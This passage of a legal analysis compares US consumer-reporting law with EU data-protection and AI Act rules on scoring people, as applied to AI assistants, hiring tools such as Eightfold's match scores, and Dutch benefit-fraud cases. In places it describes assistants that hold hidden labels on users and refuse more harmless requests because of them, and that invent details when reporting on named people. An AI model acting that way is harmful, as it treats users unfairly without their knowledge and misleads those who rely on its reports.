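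People who lost a job offer over such a file often didn't know it existed. According to the Senate's report on the bill, a person who doesn't know that a credit report caused a refusal has no chance to "tell his side of the story". Legislators also worried about computers. Computerised data banks, according to one passage in the congressional record, could reduce a person's life to "impersonal 'blips'" in an unthinking machine and make that person unemployable.

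Congress allows reporting agencies to describe a person's character and habits, but it regulates who may see the report, how accurate it must be and what the person may find out. The European ban on social scoring instead forbids some uses outright and gives no procedure for correcting the others.

### What counts as a consumer report

The Act covers "any written, oral, or other communication of any information" by a consumer reporting agency if the information bears on certain personal matters and is used, expected to be used or collected to help decide a person's eligibility for credit, insurance, employment or another purpose the Act authorises.

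A consumer reporting agency is a person or company that regularly assembles or evaluates information on consumers, for a fee or as a non-profit cooperative, to supply consumer reports to others. A landlord who calls an applicant's previous landlord isn't dealing with an agency. A company that only evaluates information others have collected can be an agency, so adding a score to someone else's data may be enough to qualify.

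These definitions are circular, because an agency is a company that supplies consumer reports and a consumer report is a report that an agency supplies. One way to avoid the circularity is to look at the company's intent. In *Kidd v. Thomson Reuters* (2019), a federal appeals court held that a vendor is an agency only if it means its reports to serve as consumer reports (*AI and Other Decision-Making Tools*, National Law Review, 2024). A public employer had turned Kidd down for a job after a search of Thomson Reuters' database wrongly showed a theft conviction, but the company had forbidden customers to use the database for hiring.

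The personal matters include creditworthiness, character, general reputation, personal characteristics and "mode of living". This list is about as broad as the AI Act's list of characteristics, and nearly everything an assistant remembers would fit it. The decorator's rent arrears bear on her creditworthiness, and the note "anxious about money" bears on her character.

The last condition, eligibility, excludes most of the information that falls outside the definition. A garage that uses a customer's age to choose a birthday card isn't deciding whether the customer is eligible for anything. The same fact can be part of a consumer report if a company sells it to an insurer for a decision on cover. Employment purposes include hiring, promotion, reassignment and keeping a job. Expected use and the purpose of collection count as well as actual use, so information can meet the condition even if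 no employer has opened the report yet.

### The exclusion for a firm's own dealings

A report is not a consumer report if it contains only information about "transactions or experiences between the consumer and the person making the report". A shop may tell another shop that a customer paid late, but the exclusion no longer applies if it adds what it heard from the customer's bank. The National Law Review gives the example of software that summarises an employer's own sales figures, and the vendor of that software probably isn't a consumer reporting agency.

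Assistants are an awkward case because people tell them about their dealings with everybody else. The provider would need a generous reading to argue that whatever the decorator typed is its own experience of her, since the arrears arose between her and her landlord. On that reading, a company could turn any fact into its own experience by getting the customer to mention it.

The exclusion fits a misuse flag much better, because the flag records how someone behaved on the provider's own service. A provider that sent only that record to a letting agent might therefore have a defence under the FCRA. In Europe, the same transfer would be one of the clearest cases of data moving into an unrelated setting.

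### Permissible purposes, disputes and adverse action notices

An agency may supply consumer reports only for purposes the Act permits, including credit, insurance, employment and a business transaction the consumer started, such as applying for a flat. The agency must take reasonable steps to check who its customers are and why they want the report. An employer also needs the person's written permission before ordering one.

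The Act also requires the agency to follow reasonable procedures to assure "maximum possible accuracy" and generally to leave out negative items older than seven years, apart from criminal convictions. The agency must show people their files on request, including the sources, and tell them who received a report for employment purposes in the past two years or for other purposes in the past year.

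When somebody disputes an entry, the agency has to investigate and then correct or delete anything inaccurate, incomplete or impossible to verify. Pullen says it has 30 days. But Pullen also points out that people need documents to support a dispute, and that agencies often dismiss complaints as frivolous unless they are expertly written. In one recent case, a nurse whose file contained information about a different person received the same letter seven times before she sued. She won $18.4 million in punitive damages.

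A company that turns someone down because of a consumer report must give them an adverse action notice saying so. The notice comes from the company that used the report, so it reaches people who have never heard of the agency that produced it. This could be the Act's most useful rule for assistants, because a user whose provider had sold her risk level to a letting agent would have no other easy way to learn why the agent had refused her. An employer generally must also send the applicant a copy of the report before making the decision final.

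People can enforce the Act themselves. It sets damages of $100 to $1,000 for each wilful violation, plus punitive damages, so a class action for many thousands of people can be very expensive.

### Marketing lists and people-search sites

Trans Union, one of the three nationwide credit bureaus, sold marketers lists of names and addresses of people who, for example, had a car loan or several credit cards. The lists contained no scores, and the buyers wanted only to send advertisements. In 1996 a federal appeals court agreed with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the Act, that bureaus generally can't supply consumer reports for targeted marketing, but it wanted better evidence that the lists were consumer reports. In 2001 the same court upheld the FTC's finding that they were, because being on a list revealed facts that lenders used to decide on credit.

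The Trans Union litigation complicates the idea that whether the Act applies depends on how information is used. The marketer's use was harmless, but the Act applied because the information came from files that existed for credit decisions. If an assistant's provider sold advertisers a list of users who are behind on the rent, drawn from files it also supplied to landlords, the Trans Union rulings would be a serious obstacle. If the provider took the information only from chats and nobody used it to decide on credit, jobs or homes, the FCRA would probably not apply. The Act therefore gives Americans little protection against advertising based on what they tell an assistant.

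In 2012 the FTC applied the FCRA beyond credit bureaus in an action against Spokeo, a people-search site whose profiles combined addresses, ages and marital status with hobbies and photographs from social networks. The FTC alleged that Spokeo had marketed these profiles to recruiters and employers without following the FCRA, and the company paid $800,000 to settle. In 2010 Spokeo had changed its terms to state that it wasn't a consumer reporting agency and that nobody should use the site for hiring or similar decisions. According to the FTC, however, it did nothing to ensure that recruiters who already had access stopped using it that way.

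Spokeo settled, so no court tested the FTC's theory, but the theory fits reasonably well with the later ruling in Kidd. Thomson Reuters could rely on its restrictions because they matched how it sold its product, whereas Spokeo had marketed to recruiters and then added a disclaimer.

### The withdrawn circular on algorithmic scores

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator for consumer finance, concluded in *Background Dossiers and Algorithmic Scores for Hiring, Promotion, and Other Employment Decisions* (2024) that third-party scores of workers often count as consumer reports. This circular, a policy statement for enforcement agencies, gives the example of a phone app that monitors drivers and sends their employers a driving score. The app's developer could be a consumer reporting agency if it also used data from sources other than the employer receiving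 the score, such as the developer's other customers or public records.

The CFPB wanted to apply the Act to software makers, which matters for general assistants. In 1997 FTC staff had written that the seller of a program for merging credit reports wasn't an agency, because it assembled nothing itself. The CFPB thought this reasoning suited programs sold once and left alone, but not software that a vendor runs and maintains for its customers. It also set aside *Zabriskie v. Fannie Mae* (2019), in which a federal appeals court held that the mortgage company Fannie Mae did not become an agency merely by licensing software that lenders used to check whether it would buy their loans.

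The CFPB's argument about training data is much weaker than its argument about data that goes into an individual report. It wrote that a company could be "assembling" consumer information if it collected data to train a scoring algorithm. If that were enough, every company that trains a language model on web pages about people would meet part of the definition of a consumer reporting agency. Learning from many people's careers is different from putting one applicant's history into a report on that applicant, and the Act's rules on accuracy and disputes make sense only for the report.

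The CFPB withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, together with its 2022 opinion on permissible purposes and two 2024 opinions on background screening and access to files, according to the bureau's *Withdrawn Guidance*. The law firm Morgan Lewis approved. Its *CFPB Revokes Guidance in Sweeping Rollback of Agency Policies and Priorities* (2025) recalls the firm's earlier objection that the bureau was trying to overturn the FTC's 2011 guidance on its own authority. But according to the National Consumer Law Center's *Federal Agency Interpretation*, the CFPB withdrew 67 documents at once, mainly because it had adopted a policy of not issuing guidance, and its notice didn't dispute the content of any of them.

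The withdrawal did not change the Act, and the circular was never binding. Individuals can still sue and make the bureau's arguments, but they can no longer cite them as the regulator's current position.

### Match scores for job applicants

Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik brought the most important test so far on 20 January 2026. They are suing Eightfold AI, whose software employers such as Microsoft and PayPal use to sort job applications. For each application, the software produces a "Match Score" from 0 to 5, in steps of half a point. The complaint describes three steps, based largely on Eightfold's own publications:

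1. A language model converts the application and the job description into a form that makes them easy to compare, so that similar jobs with different titles come out as similar.
2. The software calculates features such as the overlap in skills, the fit in seniority and the resemblance to people who have done well in the job.
3. A model that Eightfold trained on tens of millions of past applications with known outcomes combines these features into a score.

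Employers can then see the applicants as a ranked list. Kistler, who has about 19 years' experience in product and project management, applied for two jobs at PayPal in December 2025 and got no interview. The suit alleges that Eightfold supplied consumer reports without first getting the employers to certify that, as the Act requires, they were giving applicants disclosures, a copy of the report and a chance to dispute it. Kistler doesn't have to prove that the score was biased or even low.

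The complaint alleges that Eightfold collects social media profiles, location data and tracking cookies. A spokesperson told the press that the tool uses only data that candidates choose to share or that customers provide, and that the company doesn't scrape social media, according to Kulp (2026), in *Job seekers are suing an AI hiring tool*. In April the company moved to dismiss the case on legal grounds. It argues that it makes software that employers build into their own HR systems for internal use, so it isn't an agency and the Act doesn't apply, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026).

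In *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit*, the business lawyer Polenberg (2026) sides with Eightfold. He thinks courts should ask who gathered and analysed the information, who delivered a report to somebody else, and who controlled the system. These are sensible questions, but he also argues that AI tools only react to prompts, so the developer neither chooses the person nor starts the evaluation. That argument is too broad, because it also describes a credit bureau, which produces a report when a lender asks for one on a person the lender chose. He compares the vendor to a company that sells database software, but database software doesn't assess which applicant will do best.

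His question about who gathered the information is a better one. If an employer puts in its own applicants' CVs and gets back a ranking, the software looks like an internal tool. ZwillGen's *Plaintiffs Allege AI Hiring Tools Violate FCRA* (2026), a law firm's analysis, predicts that courts will look at where the inputs come from and how far the system is part of the employer's own process. The complaint's most useful allegation here is that Eightfold's privacy policy confirms that the company adds professional data from LinkedIn, GitHub and Stack Overflow to candidates' profiles. If the plaintiffs can show that such data affected the scores, Eightfold's description of itself becomes much harder to accept.

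The motion still appears to be undecided. The case had moved to a federal court in California and was at the pleading stage in late April, according to Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026). In September, Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026) still described it as a test of whether AI-generated applicant scores bring a vendor under consumer reporting law. The firm also reports that discrimination claims against another vendor, Workday, have gone further, as a court largely refused to dismiss them in June.

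Even a victory might help applicants less than they hope. Pauline Kim, an employment law professor whom Kulp interviewed, expects the Act to provide only limited transparency because Congress wrote it for an earlier era. The right to dispute errors, for example, could let Kistler correct a wrong job title, but it gives her no obvious way to argue that a prediction of 2.5 out of 5 should have been a 4, because a prediction isn't true or false in the way a job title is.

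### The SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet judgments

Eightfold's defence is much the same as one that European courts have heard from SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, whose credit score the Court of Justice classed as profiling in 2023. After a bank refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA told her the score and the general method but kept the weighting secret, and argued that it only supplied information while the bank made the decision.

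The argument matters because of Article 22 of the GDPR, the rule at issue in the Uber drivers' case. Article 22 allows solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects only if they are necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises them, or if the person has given explicit consent. When the decision relies on a contract or consent, the company must also let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

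In its 2023 judgment the court also rejected SCHUFA's defence. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the third party "draws strongly" on the result when it decides whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise the bank would owe the applicant an explanation that it couldn't give, because it didn't know how the score worked, and the agency that did know would not have to give her one.

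In Europe, the maker of a score can therefore be responsible even if it is not an agency that gathers outside data. Under Polenberg's view that responsibility follows control, SCHUFA would probably not have been responsible, because the bank controlled the loan. The European rule could be harder for a vendor like Eightfold to avoid than the American one, at least where employers seldom look beyond the top of its list of candidates.

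People can disagree about whether a decision "draws strongly" on an assessment, and having a human make the final choice doesn't settle the question. Suppose a letting agent receives 40 applications for a flat, uses an assistant's ranking to invite five people to a viewing, and chooses one after meeting them. The ranking was one of several influences on the choice among those five, but it was the only basis for rejecting the other 35.

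The ban on social scoring has a similar test and, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes, also covers an organisation that uses a score another organisation produced. So a letting agent can't avoid the ban by blaming the assistant, and the assistant's provider can't avoid it because the agent made the final choice.

A second judgment, in February 2025, concerned the person's right to an explanation. A phone company in Austria had refused a woman a contract worth about €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A formula or a copy of the algorithm wouldn't be enough, because few people could understand it, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result could be. If the credit agency claims a trade secret, it has to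 show the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the agency's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

That suggestion suits language models because, although nobody can yet give a short and faithful account of why a model rated a tenant 6 out of 10, the provider can change the rent history, rerun the request many times and report the results. An assessor would use the same paired test to detect worse treatment.

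### Credit scoring and hiring as high-risk uses

The AI Act places these decisions in a high-risk category, between banned and ordinary uses. Annex III, which lists the high-risk uses, includes AI systems intended to evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score, except those used to detect financial fraud. It also includes systems for filtering job applications, evaluating candidates, deciding on promotion and dismissal, and pricing life and health insurance. Legislators have postponed the duties for these systems on risk management, data quality, transparency and human oversight to December 2027.

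The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses, adopted in 2024, mentions public benefits and services but, surprisingly, not the private rental market. A system that estimates whether a tenant will keep up with the rent could still be covered as an evaluation of creditworthiness. A system that rates whether a tenant will be quiet or look after the flat probably couldn't, so tenants would have to rely mainly on the social scoring ban and the GDPR.

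A general assistant isn't high-risk merely because somebody could use it to rank job applicants. But under Article 25, a company that changes the purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. If the decorator sets up an assistant to score everyone who applies to work for her, she may become responsible for documentation and testing that she can't realistically do. The rule makes sense for a bank, which can afford the testing. It is more practical for a business with two employees to have the assistant summarise the applications without scoring them.

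A high-risk system can still fall under the ban. A credit scoring system could meet every technical requirement and still break Article 5(1)(c) if a lender used it to price loans according to customers' friendships.

American states are also starting to regulate by type of decision. Epstein Becker Green reports that Colorado repealed its broad AI law in May and replaced it with narrower notice and disclosure duties for companies that use automated technology in "consequential decisions". The new duties take effect on 1 January 2027.

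### One spending summary, three uses

In October the decorator uploads six months of bank statements and asks the assistant where her money goes. It finds that she spent more than she earned in four of the six months, paid the rent late twice and spent €210 a month on eating out. It adds that she is "likely to miss a payment" by January. To compare the two legal systems, suppose the same thing happens to a decorator in Ohio. The figures and the uses of the assessment below are invented.

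| Use of the summary | FCRA, in Ohio | Article 22 GDPR, in Ghent | Social scoring ban, in Ghent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant shows it to her | Not a consumer report | No decision about her | Nobody treats her worse |
| The provider uses it to refuse her monthly instalments for a yearly plan | Not a consumer report if it goes to nobody else | Possibly applies, if no person takes part | Depends on relevance and proportion |
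| The provider sends it to a landlord, who turns her down | Probably a consumer report, if this is a regular paid service | Applies to the provider if the landlord draws strongly on it | Applies to both, if the treatment is of a forbidden kind |

The summary on her own screen raises the fewest problems, even though it contains a prediction and some unflattering facts. She asked for it, and a harsh summary may be what she needs. The provider still has to comply with the GDPR when it processes her bank statements, and should not keep them for other purposes without good grounds.

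Under US law, the refusal of instalments falls outside the FCRA because the Act regulates reports that pass from one party to another, and here nothing passes. The provider doesn't need the own-dealings exclusion, which would fit badly anyway, since the statements record her dealings with shops and a landlord. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act would generally require a company to give reasons for refusing credit, but she would have no credit file at the provider to inspect and dispute.

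The European ban on social scoring has no exception for a company's own use of a score. Refusing her instalments may still be lawful, because income and late payments are relevant to whether she can pay that way, and having to pay the whole price at once is a mild consequence. The conclusion would change if the provider used the same prediction to send her questions to a cheaper model, because paying rent late has nothing to do with how good an answer she should get about a tax form. An American provider could do the same without breaching the FCRA, so the European rule is stricter on this point.

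The FCRA lets affiliated companies share information about their own dealings with a customer fairly freely, and other information if the customer has had notice and a chance to opt out. A provider with a lending subsidiary could therefore pass on more than an outsider might expect. In Europe, by contrast, two settings aren't related just because they share an owner.

Most of the American rules become relevant when the provider sends the summary to a landlord. The provider has evaluated information that bears on the decorator's credit and way of life, and it knows the landlord will use the summary to choose a tenant. If it does this regularly and for a fee, it looks like a tenant-screening agency. It would then have to check the landlord's purpose, keep the data accurate and handle disputes, and the landlord would have to tell the decorator that the report contributed to the refusal. A provider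 that sent one summary by mistake would probably not be an agency, because it doesn't supply such reports regularly, and the decorator would have to rely on privacy law.

In Ghent, the provider would first need a lawful basis for sending her data. Her consent would be doubtful if she couldn't get the flat without it. The landlord has a fair reason to ask about late rent, but much less reason to see that she spent €210 on eating out. A statement that her income is at least three times the rent would answer the landlord's question without disclosing either figure.

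She might also send the summary to the landlord herself. That looks like handing over a payslip, and in that case the provider has supplied nothing to anyone else. That is harder to argue if the provider adds a "Share with landlord" button, advertises the summaries to letting agents and charges them for access. Her instruction would give the provider a permissible purpose under the FCRA but wouldn't remove the duties of accuracy and correction.

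### A report on a named stranger

So far, the assistant has assessed its own user. Now suppose a letting agent types the decorator's name into an assistant with web search and asks whether she would be a reliable tenant. The assistant reads her business website, some customer reviews, an old forum post about a bad back and a court notice, and replies that she is a "moderate risk".

The information clearly concerns matters the FCRA covers, and the agent has stated a purpose that the Act also covers. It is harder to say whether the assistant's provider is a consumer reporting agency, because the answers to Polenberg's questions are mixed. The agent chose the person and started the search. The provider's software chose the sources, determined what was important and wrote the verdict, and the provider delivered the result to a paying customer.

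The provider could rely on *Kidd* to argue that it never meant to supply consumer reports, since an assistant that also writes poems and explains tax forms is very different from a screening service. This argument is strongest if the provider's terms forbid tenant screening and the assistant declines to rate people for it. It is weaker if the assistant complies every time, because the provider would then be regularly selling such reports while stating that it doesn't, much as the FTC accused Spokeo of doing. *Zabriskie* helps the provider less than it seems to, because the court relied partly on its view that Congress hadn't meant to cover Fannie Mae, and Fannie Mae's software was for deciding which loans Fannie Mae itself would buy.

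An ordinary search engine would show the agent the same pages, and it would be absurd to call every search engine a credit bureau, which is a good reason not to read the Act too widely. But the assistant also combines the pages and evaluates the person, and an agent who reads "moderate risk" may never open the sources. A sensible rule would apply the Act to an assistant that rates a named person's suitability as a tenant, employee or borrower, but not to one that finds public pages and attributes each fact to its source. Congress hasn't drawn this line, and neither the FTC nor the CFPB has current guidance that clearly does, so a careful provider would avoid anything close to such a rating.

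Mistaken identity is the most obvious danger. The court notice may concern another woman with the same name. Credit bureaus have this problem even though they hold addresses and dates of birth, and somebody who asks an assistant about a stranger may supply only a name and a town. In 2025 the CFPB withdrew its 2021 opinion on matching people by name alone, along with other documents. Pullen also mentions that AI systems can invent plausible details, such as missed payments. The victim can correct a mistake in a bureau's file, but an assistant may write a new report for each letting agent who asks, and each report could contain a different mistake.

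European law applies whether or not the provider is an agency. Because the letting agent uses the assistant professionally, it is a deployer under the AI Act and is responsible under the GDPR for what it does with the answer. The rating is a score, it draws on material from several years, and the forum post about the decorator's back comes from a setting unrelated to renting. If the agent turns her down because of that post, all the conditions of the ban are probably met. If the agent relies only on a recent and genuine judgment for unpaid rent, the data is relevant and the refusal is easier to justify.

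An employer who made the same request would also be using the assistant for a purpose on the high-risk list. Someone who looked up a new neighbour out of curiosity would have no deployer duties under the AI Act, and the GDPR probably wouldn't apply to them, though the provider would still have duties.

The stranger's main disadvantage is that she doesn't know about the assessment. She may have no account with the provider, and so no memory page to read, warning to appeal or data export to download. In the United States, she would get an adverse action notice only if the answer counted as a consumer report. In the EU, the GDPR generally requires a company that obtains someone's personal data from another source to tell that person within a month, so the letting agent should inform her whether or not it rents her the flat. Few agents are likely to do so after typing a name into a chat window.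 She can ask the agent for a copy of the data it holds on her, but she would first have to suspect that an assessment existed.

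## Finding and proving a breach

To enforce the law in a case like the letting agent's, somebody has to discover the rating, identify the company responsible and get the right authority to act. The authority then has to establish what effect the rating had, using records that mostly belong to the companies it suspects. The AI Act gives regulators strong powers to obtain those records.

### Who answers when a customer does the scoring

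The letting agent is responsible for the agency's use of the assistant. The European Commission expects deployers not to use any AI system in a prohibited way or bypass a provider's safeguards. The provider has its own duty to prevent foreseeable misuse, so the same refusal could put both in breach.

Providers pass part of this responsibility on through their terms. OpenAI's *Complying with the EU AI Act’s Prohibited Practices Requirements* prohibits individual users, developers and business customers from using its services for practices the Act bans, including social scoring.

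That instruction does what the Commission asks of a provider's contract terms, but it will rarely stop anyone. It repeats the legal test almost word for word, and a letting agent who thinks of the task as "shortlisting tenants" won't recognise the work as social scoring. An example would help more, such as telling customers not to use material about a named person's health or hobbies to rate them as a tenant.

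A provider might argue that it can only give customers instructions. The Commission accepts this argument for some bans, because the provider of a general-purpose system often can't tell why a customer is using it. For example, a tool that recognises emotions at work is lawful for medical or safety reasons and otherwise forbidden. But the Commission's footnote listing these bans includes crime prediction and live facial recognition, and leaves out social scoring. The list isn't exhaustive, so a provider could still make this argument about social scoring, but it shouldn't rely on it.

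The Commission also expects a provider to act once it learns that a particular customer is misusing its system. It mentions providers that run the system on their own platform and already carry out checks, as the companies behind the main assistants do. These companies don't have to read every letting agent's chats, but one that ignores a complaint naming the agent is in a much worse position than one that never heard about the case.

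### The AI Office or a national authority

The decorator could complain to her national authority or to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. The European Union's amending law of July 2026 makes the AI Office "exclusively competent" for AI systems that run on a general-purpose model from the same provider or corporate group. This makes the Commission's Guidelines of February 2025, which say that national authorities enforce the bans, out of date for the main assistants. *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that the old text let the office monitor and supervise such systems but did not make it exclusively competent.

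ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on their makers' own models, so the AI Office supervises them. Exceptions apply to certain regulated products, critical infrastructure, the courts, and systems from police, border authorities and some financial institutions. The office is also responsible for AI systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine.

The AI Office's exclusive competence covers deployers only if they belong to the same corporate group as the provider. A letting agency doesn't, so the Belgian authority supervises the agency while the AI Office supervises the assistant it used.

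| Situation | Who answers | Who supervises |
|---|---|---|
| The provider flags or ranks its own users | The provider | AI Office |
| A letting agent ranks tenants with the provider's assistant | The agent for the use, the provider for what it could foresee and feasibly prevent | National authority for the agent, AI Office for the provider |
| A start-up sells tenant screening that runs on another company's model | The start-up as provider, the agent as deployer | National authority |
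| The decorator looks up a neighbour out of curiosity | The provider only | AI Office |

In the second case, each supervisor can obtain half of the evidence. The Belgian authority can ask the agent for the chat, which should contain both the question and the rating. It can't supervise the provider, so it would have to send the AI Office a reasoned request that names the company, describes the facts and explains why it suspects a breach. Within four months, the office must either announce that it will act or give its reasons for not acting. This deadline applies only to requests from authorities. A person who complains directly has no such guarantee, although the office may act on individual complaints.

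A single supervisor for each big assistant should make more consistent decisions than 27 would. National authorities may also lack the staff, and the amending law mentions delays in setting them up. The drawback is that one office, which also oversees the models behind the assistants, has to decide whether a decorator's refused invoice is worth investigating.

Its officials may demand information, enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal offices during an inspection. They may also order a company to keep data that it would otherwise delete. The office's most useful power for finding a hidden score is that it can order companies to provide access to their AI systems and explain them. The Act's specific rules on access to training data and source code refer to high-risk systems, which general assistants usually aren't. With access to the running system, officials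 could send the same request with and without a label, and see the internal records that the decorator's memory page omits.

### What the company has to show

Paragraph 171 of the Guidelines says that when an authority checks a scoring practice, the provider and the deployer must show, each within their own responsibilities, that the practice is legitimate and justified. They have to explain how the system works and what types and sources of data it uses. They also have to show that they collected the data lawfully, that the data relates to the setting in which they use the score, that the system performs as intended, and that any worse treatment is justified and proportionate.

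Under paragraph 172, meeting the Act's requirements for high-risk systems may also help. This matters little for a general assistant now, because those requirements don't yet apply to credit and hiring, and an assistant that only flags its own users isn't on the high-risk list. A provider can still use the requirements as a model for its records.

The table lists records, based on paragraph 171, that an assessor could ask for. The Commission doesn't prescribe these records, and the entries for the decorator's misuse flag are invented.

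| What the company has to show | A record that would show it | The decorator's flag |
|---|---|---|
| A legitimate purpose | A dated decision on what the score is for and who may use it | Preventing misuse of the assistant |
| Relevant data, lawfully collected | A list of every input, with its source, date and legal basis | The phone question in June, but not the rent |
| A system that works as intended | Error rates on a realistic sample, for each version of the software | Share of flags that fresh reviewers confirmed |
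| No use in another setting | Logs of every program and team that read the score | Read by the safety team only |
| Justified, proportionate treatment | The reason for each measure, its expiry date and the result of any appeal | Caution about locks for three months |
| No unplanned side effects | Results of paired-profile audits for each label | Same help with invoices as other users |

The access logs are probably the most valuable of these. A company can quickly write a convincing purpose statement, even after an investigation has begun, but it is much harder to invent months of logs that agree with the rest of its systems. If the logs show that the advertising software read the decorator's flag every day, the purpose statement is wrong.

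Keeping such records also means keeping more information about people, which is in tension with the GDPR's rule that companies should collect no more personal data than they need. A provider could reduce the conflict by logging which program read which type of score, with a code in place of the person's name, and by deleting individual entries after a fixed period. It can't sensibly delete everything, because if it overwrites the decorator's memory entries each night and keeps no copies, it can't show what the model received on the day of a disputed answer.

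Paragraph 171 shifts the burden of proof less than it seems to, because the Guidelines aren't binding and the text of the ban contains no such rule. To impose a fine, the AI Office must first adopt a decision finding a breach, after giving the company its preliminary findings and access to the file. A court reviewing a fine of hundreds of millions of euros would probably expect the office to prove its case. A company's failure to explain its score therefore gives the regulator a strong argument but doesn't prove a breach by itself. The paragraph also concerns checks by authorities, so it wouldn't directly help the decorator if she sued.

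The GDPR supports this approach more firmly because it requires providers to demonstrate that they handle personal data lawfully. An authority that can't prove social scoring may still be able to rely on a provider's failure to show that it handled the same data lawfully.

### How scoring came to light in the Netherlands

The Netherlands has some of the best-documented cases of scoring by public authorities, and the Commission cites Dutch material for its example of a tax authority that profiles parents. None of the cases below began with someone seeing a score.

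In 2013 the Dutch tax administration began using a self-learning "risk classification model" to estimate which applications for childcare benefit were likely to contain errors. Amnesty International gives "single mother" as an example of the model's criteria. The administration wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters. The parents saw only a demand for repayment, often of everything they had received, which could come to tens of thousands of euros.

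Eva González Pérez, a lawyer whose clients used the same childminding agency, realised that the tax administration was treating them all alike. In 2017 the national ombudsman published a report on 232 of these families, whom officials had suspected as a group because of their agency. The newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws kept investigating, members of parliament pressed ministers for documents, and after a parliamentary inquiry the government resigned in January 2021. The role of the software and of nationality data became clear late in this process. In December 2021 the data protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million under the GDPR for unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data.

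The fraud register FSV became public in a similar way. The tax administration shut it down in February 2020, after *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws reported on it. The register held the names of about 270,000 people, many of whom didn't know they were on it. The data protection authority imposed a €3.7 million fine in April 2022.

SyRI, short for System Risk Indication, was a Dutch government program that combined files from several agencies to pick out people for fraud checks. According to Amnesty International, the files included debts, water and electricity use, and household composition, and the government used the program five times between 2015 and 2019. Civil society organisations took the state to court without waiting for a victim to come forward. In February 2020 a court in The Hague held that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention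 on Human Rights. The state hadn't disclosed the risk model, so the judges couldn't check how it worked, and they counted this against the state.

SyRI is the closest of these cases to the approach in paragraph 171. The organisations didn't have to prove what the secret model did to any particular household, because the state couldn't show that its safeguards were adequate. Individuals usually have a harder time. In December 2020 the Netherlands' highest court for social security cases considered a Moroccan-Dutch family whom a joint inspection project in Eindhoven had singled out, and held only that discriminatory selection couldn't be ruled out.

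All three systems broke general privacy and data protection laws, but the AI Act might not have covered them all. A register like FSV may involve no AI. From 2012 to June 2023, the student finance agency DUO used a risk profile to choose students for home visits. The profile considered the type of education and the distance between the student's home and the parents' address. People had written its rules in advance, and Amnesty International considers it unclear whether the Act applies to such systems. Amnesty International argues that authorities should take a discriminatory system offline whether or not it counts as AI, and worries that attention to the new Act could distract them from older software.

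### Why an assistant's scores are harder to find

The Dutch parents received letters demanding money, which their lawyer could compare. A user whom an assistant treats slightly worse has no similar evidence.

In the earlier audit, the invented label "in debt" raised refusals of harmless requests from 6% to 9%. A user who sends 20 such requests a month would expect 1.2 refusals without the label and 1.8 with it. That is one extra refusal about every seven weeks, which the user would not notice. But if 100,000 such users have the label, the assistant wrongly refuses 60,000 more requests each month.

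The legal test makes a breach harder to find because Article 5(1)(c) covers an evaluation or classification based on what it leads to, whatever the company calls it. Engineers may call it a "segment", a "priority" or a "context summary", or store it only as a list of learned numbers. An inspector who searches the company's files for "social score" is therefore unlikely to find it.

An investigator does better to start from the decisions. They can list the points where the product treats users differently, such as refusals, usage limits, choice of model, advertisements and prices, and then check which stored information feeds each one. If a field changes an outcome, they can test whether it is a score, whatever it is called. This method will miss conclusions that the model draws afresh from a saved chat history, because no field stores them. Finding those requires tests on the running system.

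Outsiders have fewer ways to get evidence about AI assistants than the Dutch campaigners had in their case. Members of parliament can demand documents from a minister but not from a private company, and freedom of information laws generally don't cover private companies. The EU's Digital Services Act provides for independent audits and gives researchers access to data, but only for designated services. CFG's *Enforcement spotlight* (2026), an analysis by a European think tank, argues that one-to-one chatbot conversations fall outside that law. The audit and data access rules could still apply to ChatGPT's search function. OpenAI had reported 120.4 million monthly users for it in the EU, nearly three times the threshold for a very large search engine, but in spring 2026 the Commission had not yet decided whether to designate it.

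That leaves three realistic sources of evidence:

- Users can pool what they have. One GDPR access request shows how a company handled one person, but a few hundred from people with different histories could show a pattern. The Dutch fine against Uber began with drivers' complaints, and researchers have already collected ChatGPT histories in this way. The weak point is that companies may leave internal labels out of their replies.
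- Employees know the field names. The European Commission has a secure tool for whistleblowers who want to report breaches of the AI Act. One engineer who can say which table holds the risk level, and which services read it, could save an inspector months.
- Competitors, journalists and consumer groups can run paired accounts. They can show a difference in treatment, though not its cause inside the company.

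The Commission also has a complaint tool that anyone can use. The AI Act requires authorities to take complaints into account but gives complainants no right to a decision. A complaint to a data protection authority is stronger in this respect, because the GDPR lets people go to court if the authority fails to deal with it. The decorator would benefit from filing both.

### Cases and fines so far

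No authority appears to have announced a social scoring case by early December 2026, almost two years after the ban took effect. Denmark's digital regulator came closest when it announced in September that it had completed its first inspections for prohibited AI practices, which covered telemarketing among other areas (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*, 2026). A call centre is a more obvious place to look for software that reads employees' emotions, which the Act also bans, than for social scoring.

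The AI Office has also started with other issues. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* that the Commission sent its first information requests under the new powers to more than 30 companies on 1 September. The requests dealt with safety, security and copyright.

The lack of public cases is weak evidence that nobody is breaking the ban. The AI Office must publish its decisions on breaches and on binding commitments, but these come at the end of a case, and it need not announce every preliminary inquiry. National authorities report prohibited practices to the Commission once a year. The office also received its exclusive role only in July 2026, so a complaint from that summer could easily still be waiting for a first reply.

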